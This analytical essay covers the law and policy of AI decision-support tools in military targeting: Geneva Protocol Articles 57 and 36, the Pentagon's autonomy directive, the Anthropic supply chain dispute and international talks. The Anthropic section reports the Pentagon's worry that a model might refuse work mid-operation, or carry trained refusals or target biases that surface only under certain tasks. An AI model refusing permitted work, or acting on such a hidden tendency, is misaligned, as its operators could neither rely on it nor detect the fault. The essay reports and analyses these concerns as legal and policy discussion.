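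The strongest single case for trusting a machine's identification dates from 1988, when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner. If they had accepted their combat system's output, the passengers would have lived. But this is one case, and the system was identifying an aircraft rather than recommending targets from a list.

War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a permanent critic that tests every targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Such a critic might have flagged a football field as unusual for a naval facility. The idea is promising but still only a proposal, and the critic would need sources other than those used for the recommendation.

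Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The data are also too weak to show that it increased harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from one harmful strike in five to one in seven, at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 680 strikes with the software and 680 comparable strikes without it. Somalia had 217 strikes across both periods. The more than 12,000 targets in Iran would be enough, provided that the Pentagon recorded which tools contributed to each strike, some comparable strikes did not use them, and the Pentagon investigated civilian harm from both groups.

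## What law and policy require of the people who rely on these systems

An officer who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether an analyst or a program nominated the target. The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties more fully than any other treaty, but it does not mention software. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the protocol's main rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds every state.

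### What Article 57 asks

Article 57 of the Protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers the staff who build a target list as well as the commander. They must take constant care to spare civilians. The article also sets more specific duties, each of which requires something different from decision-support software.

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. For this they need evidence about the target itself, such as a recent image.
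- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics. A program that displays a single plan gives them nothing to choose from.
- They must judge whether the attack would be proportionate, and refrain if it would not. An estimate of "no civilians present" helps only if they know what kinds of people the program can detect.
- If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. New information therefore has to reach someone who can still stop it.
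- If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. Software that silently drops the lower-ranked targets may hide the one they ought to attack.

A lot depends on what "feasible" means. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. It added that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them.

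Better software can make more checks feasible. If a platform can display the age of an image next to each target, an officer can hardly claim that checking the age was impracticable. The duty to verify also falls on the people who set the pace of review, so a headquarters that gives its reviewers 20 seconds per file would have to show that the military situation required that pace.

### Relying on a recommendation that nobody can explain

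Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people use automated tools to support these judgements, and that there is some limit to how far they may rely on those tools. The disagreement is over where that limit lies.

Those who read the law permissively can point out that commanders have always acted on reports from informants whose motives they could only guess at, and on radar tracks whose signal processing they had never studied. Article 57 concerns facts about the target, such as whether a warehouse contains rockets, and does not address how a source reached its conclusion. An officer who compares a recommendation with a fresh image and sees a launcher has verified the target, even if the network picked it because of a shadow. On this view, the law requires a reasonable judgement based on the available information, but not insight into the neural network.

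On the stricter reading, verifying a claim means testing it against something else, so an officer who has only the recommendation and accepts it has not verified it. A commander can weigh an informant's report because the informant has a record and can answer questions. Someone who knows neither the evidence behind a program's output nor how often the program errs in similar conditions cannot judge how much weight to give that output. Dorsey and Bo examine the duty to take precautions across the targeting cycle and dispute the common assumption that decision support is harmless because it only assists people. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice erodes duties that depend on the circumstances of each attack.

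These readings conflict less than they seem to. Both require an officer to check something, and neither requires a view inside the network. Under either reading, an officer could rely on a recommendation confirmed by a fresh image but should not rely on a score alone from an untested program. It is harder to say whether an officer may rely on a score alone when the program has a good test record.

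Bruun and Bo, two researchers who studied bias in military AI, imagine a program that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers in the area also use them. Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, 20 of them fighters, and the program marks 90 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else. Both rates sound good, but the program marks 18 fighters and about 20 civilians, so only about half the people it marks are fighters. The next district also has 20 fighters among 1,000 adults, but many migrant workers there use prepaid cards, and the program marks 10 percent of the civilians. It marks 18 fighters and 98 civilians, so only about 16 percent of the people it marks are fighters.

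An officer who saw only a name and a score could not tell the two districts apart. If the screen gave the phone card as the main reason, an officer who knew the area could discount it. An auditor who measured the error rate in the second district could also raise the alarm without knowing anything about phone cards, so an explanation is one way to assess reliability but not the only one. The Protocol sets no percentage for certainty, but it says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. When half the marks are wrong, let alone five in six, it is hard to see how a mark alone could be enough.

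Bruun and Bo also worry that software may overlook some civilians. For example, a program that estimates how many civilians are near a target may miss people in wheelchairs if its training data contained few of them. The commander would then weigh an underestimate of civilian harm against the military advantage. They say the duty of constant care arguably requires attackers to take account of such differences within a population, and that measures against bias may be a legal obligation rather than just good practice. They want several layers of verification for decision support and training data that represents the local population, but concede that collecting this data can mean more surveillance of the same civilians.

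A strike made in honest error can be lawful if the people involved did what was feasible. States agree that responsibility cannot pass from people to a machine, but Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to assigning it. Investigators may be unable to establish why the software produced its output, and many people will have contributed, from developers to the officer who approved the strike. Audit trails help more with the second obstacle than the first.

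### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of the same Protocol, from which the campaign group took its name, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States reviews new weapons under its own regulations.

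According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that the duty of legal review covers two types of decision support: software integrated into a weapon platform, which is part of a "means" of warfare, and software that influences how people use weapons, which amounts to a "method". States have not yet settled the question systematically. The first claim is easy to accept, since a missile's aiming software is part of the missile. The second is so broad that it could cover even weather forecasts, which few lawyers would want to review.

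A narrower test would cover only software that can add an object to a target list, remove one, or change the estimate of civilian harm. It would include a platform like Maven but exclude weather software. This test resembles Klonowska's for "decision-making" software.

Reviewers would also have to ask whether a staff that uses target-ranking software as intended, at the intended pace, can still meet its duties under Article 57. For a missile, they ask whether a crew can direct it at a particular military target, but that question doesn't fit software that does not itself strike targets. To answer the Article 57 question, they would need test results, the planned number of targets for each staff member to review, and a look at the screen the staff would use. They would also need to repeat the review after important updates. For instance, adding a language model to a platform that previously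 sorted images could change both its errors and the workload.

### American rules

The main Pentagon rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It applies to weapon systems, including weapons whose software alerts an operator to potential targets. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. A separate platform that ranks targets for military staff is not a weapon system, so these reviews do not cover it, however much it influences the target list.

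In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) calls this a regulatory gap in target development. He wants the Pentagon to make meaningful human control its standard from target development through the attack, and thinks it already applies such a standard in effect, though in a disjointed way.

He also wants the Pentagon to stop asking whether there is a "human in the loop", because the answer depends on what counts as the loop. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only supervises if the loop is the control of speed and distance. Likewise, the artillery targeter who clicked "accept" was in the loop for the target list but perhaps not for the strike. The phrase also doesn't specify how much the person must contribute. DiNapoli cites one rule that defines the loop broadly. A 2024 White House framework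 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to advice, which few rules on conventional targeting cover.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 focused more on access to AI than on limits on it. That month Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Such a clause stops a supplier from forbidding lawful uses. It leaves Article 57 fully in force but gives the officer who must comply with that article nothing more to inspect.

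Congress has not yet filled the gap in the law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July, and the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges legislators to include safeguards in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The two chambers are still negotiating the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. The AI Guardrails Act, a separate bill, is also still a proposal. At the 16 September hearing that Oliverio covered, witnesses warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. If so, a law that required only human approval would achieve little.

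### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" clause led to a court case over who may limit what a military AI system does. Bot Mutiny summarises the history from the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses within three days, and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

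The Pentagon argues that it cannot depend on software that might refuse to work during an operation, because it fears that a refusal could cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department gave as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms.

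Anthropic replies that the law on supply chain risks requires a hostile motive and that nobody has shown one. In its latest petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it adds that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It argues that the ruling against it gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

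Two courts reached different results because Hegseth relied on two statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that one statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and the other the risk that "any person" will. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the decision under the first statute. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the appeal court in Washington upheld the decision under the second statute by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon did not need to show hostile intent, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

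The exclusion therefore remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

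How much the dispute concerns decision support depends on whose description of Anthropic's terms is right. The two prohibitions the court describes seem to let military staff use Claude to rank targets, as long as people decide on each attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the company also forbids "battlefield management applications", which would rule out much of what decision-support software does. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon does not currently use Claude for "war activities". It also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

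The ruling also bears on inspection, since the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the delivered model, and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The concern about training is still reasonable. A staff can print a no-strike list and check every entry, but it can discover a trained refusal, or a trained tendency to recommend the wrong target, only by giving the model a task that triggers it. An "any lawful use" clause reveals neither. A supplier that has openly objected to certain uses may be more likely to train refusals into its model, but a buyer would have to test any supplier's model for both faults.

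### Where the international talks stand

The main international talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

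The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will instead spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether to make it binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had backed a call for negotiations. Decisions in Geneva require consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal even if that many states support it.

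The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts other autonomous weapons. Its position on decision support is milder: it has stressed that people must keep their agency in decisions on the use of force and wants legal reviews of some systems, but the prohibitions it proposes apply only to weapons.

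Two other sets of talks cover military AI as a whole, so they can include decision support. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits produced a "Blueprint for action" in September of that year. Both documents affirm that international law applies and that people remain responsible, but neither is legally binding.

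The table sets out what each instrument lets someone inspect.

| Instrument | What someone must examine | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | The target's status, the expected harm and less harmful alternatives | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before the attack and while they can still stop it |
| Article 36 | Whether using a new weapon, means or method would be lawful | The state that develops or acquires it | From study to adoption |
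| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon's design and testing | Senior Pentagon officials | Before development and before fielding |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Nothing | Nobody | Never |
| General Assembly resolution and REAIM blueprint | Nothing binding | Each state as it sees fit | No fixed time |
| Future instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided | The expert group has two years to develop it |

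None of the rules in the table expressly requires staff to establish how a network arrived at a recommendation. Article 57 is the only binding one of these that clearly applies whenever a staff uses decision support to plan an attack, and it leaves the staff to work out which checks are feasible.

### Three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with decision support internationally.

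They could add it to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade on how people supervise machines, and much of what they have learned applies. But they deliberately avoid focusing on any particular technology, so they might give little attention to problems specific to AI, such as how armed forces collect data. They might also miss lessons from medicine and policing, where regulators already deal with AI advice. The November outcome makes this option harder still, because the expert group has two years for a subject on which the major powers disagree, and any party could block a wider mandate.

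A second possibility is a separate process for decision support, either within the General Assembly or REAIM or as a working group alongside the existing expert group. Its members could study data collection and human rights as well as the law of armed conflict. They would need money, experts, and time to agree on what counts as decision support. They might also produce rules that contradict those for autonomous weapons. A Patriot battery could fall under one set of rules in manual mode and another in auto-fire mode, which would be acceptable only if the two sets were compatible.

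Governments could also rely only on general rules for military AI. This is the most flexible option and probably the easiest to agree on. It would likely produce statements such as "humans remain responsible", which are too general for a headquarters to work out from them how long a review should take or which records to keep.

Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three, and recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process. Such a process seems most likely to produce rules that a reviewer would notice, such as a requirement that the software display the age of the evidence and log every option it discards. But it would take years, and in the meantime any state can extend its own weapon reviews to target-ranking software without asking the others.
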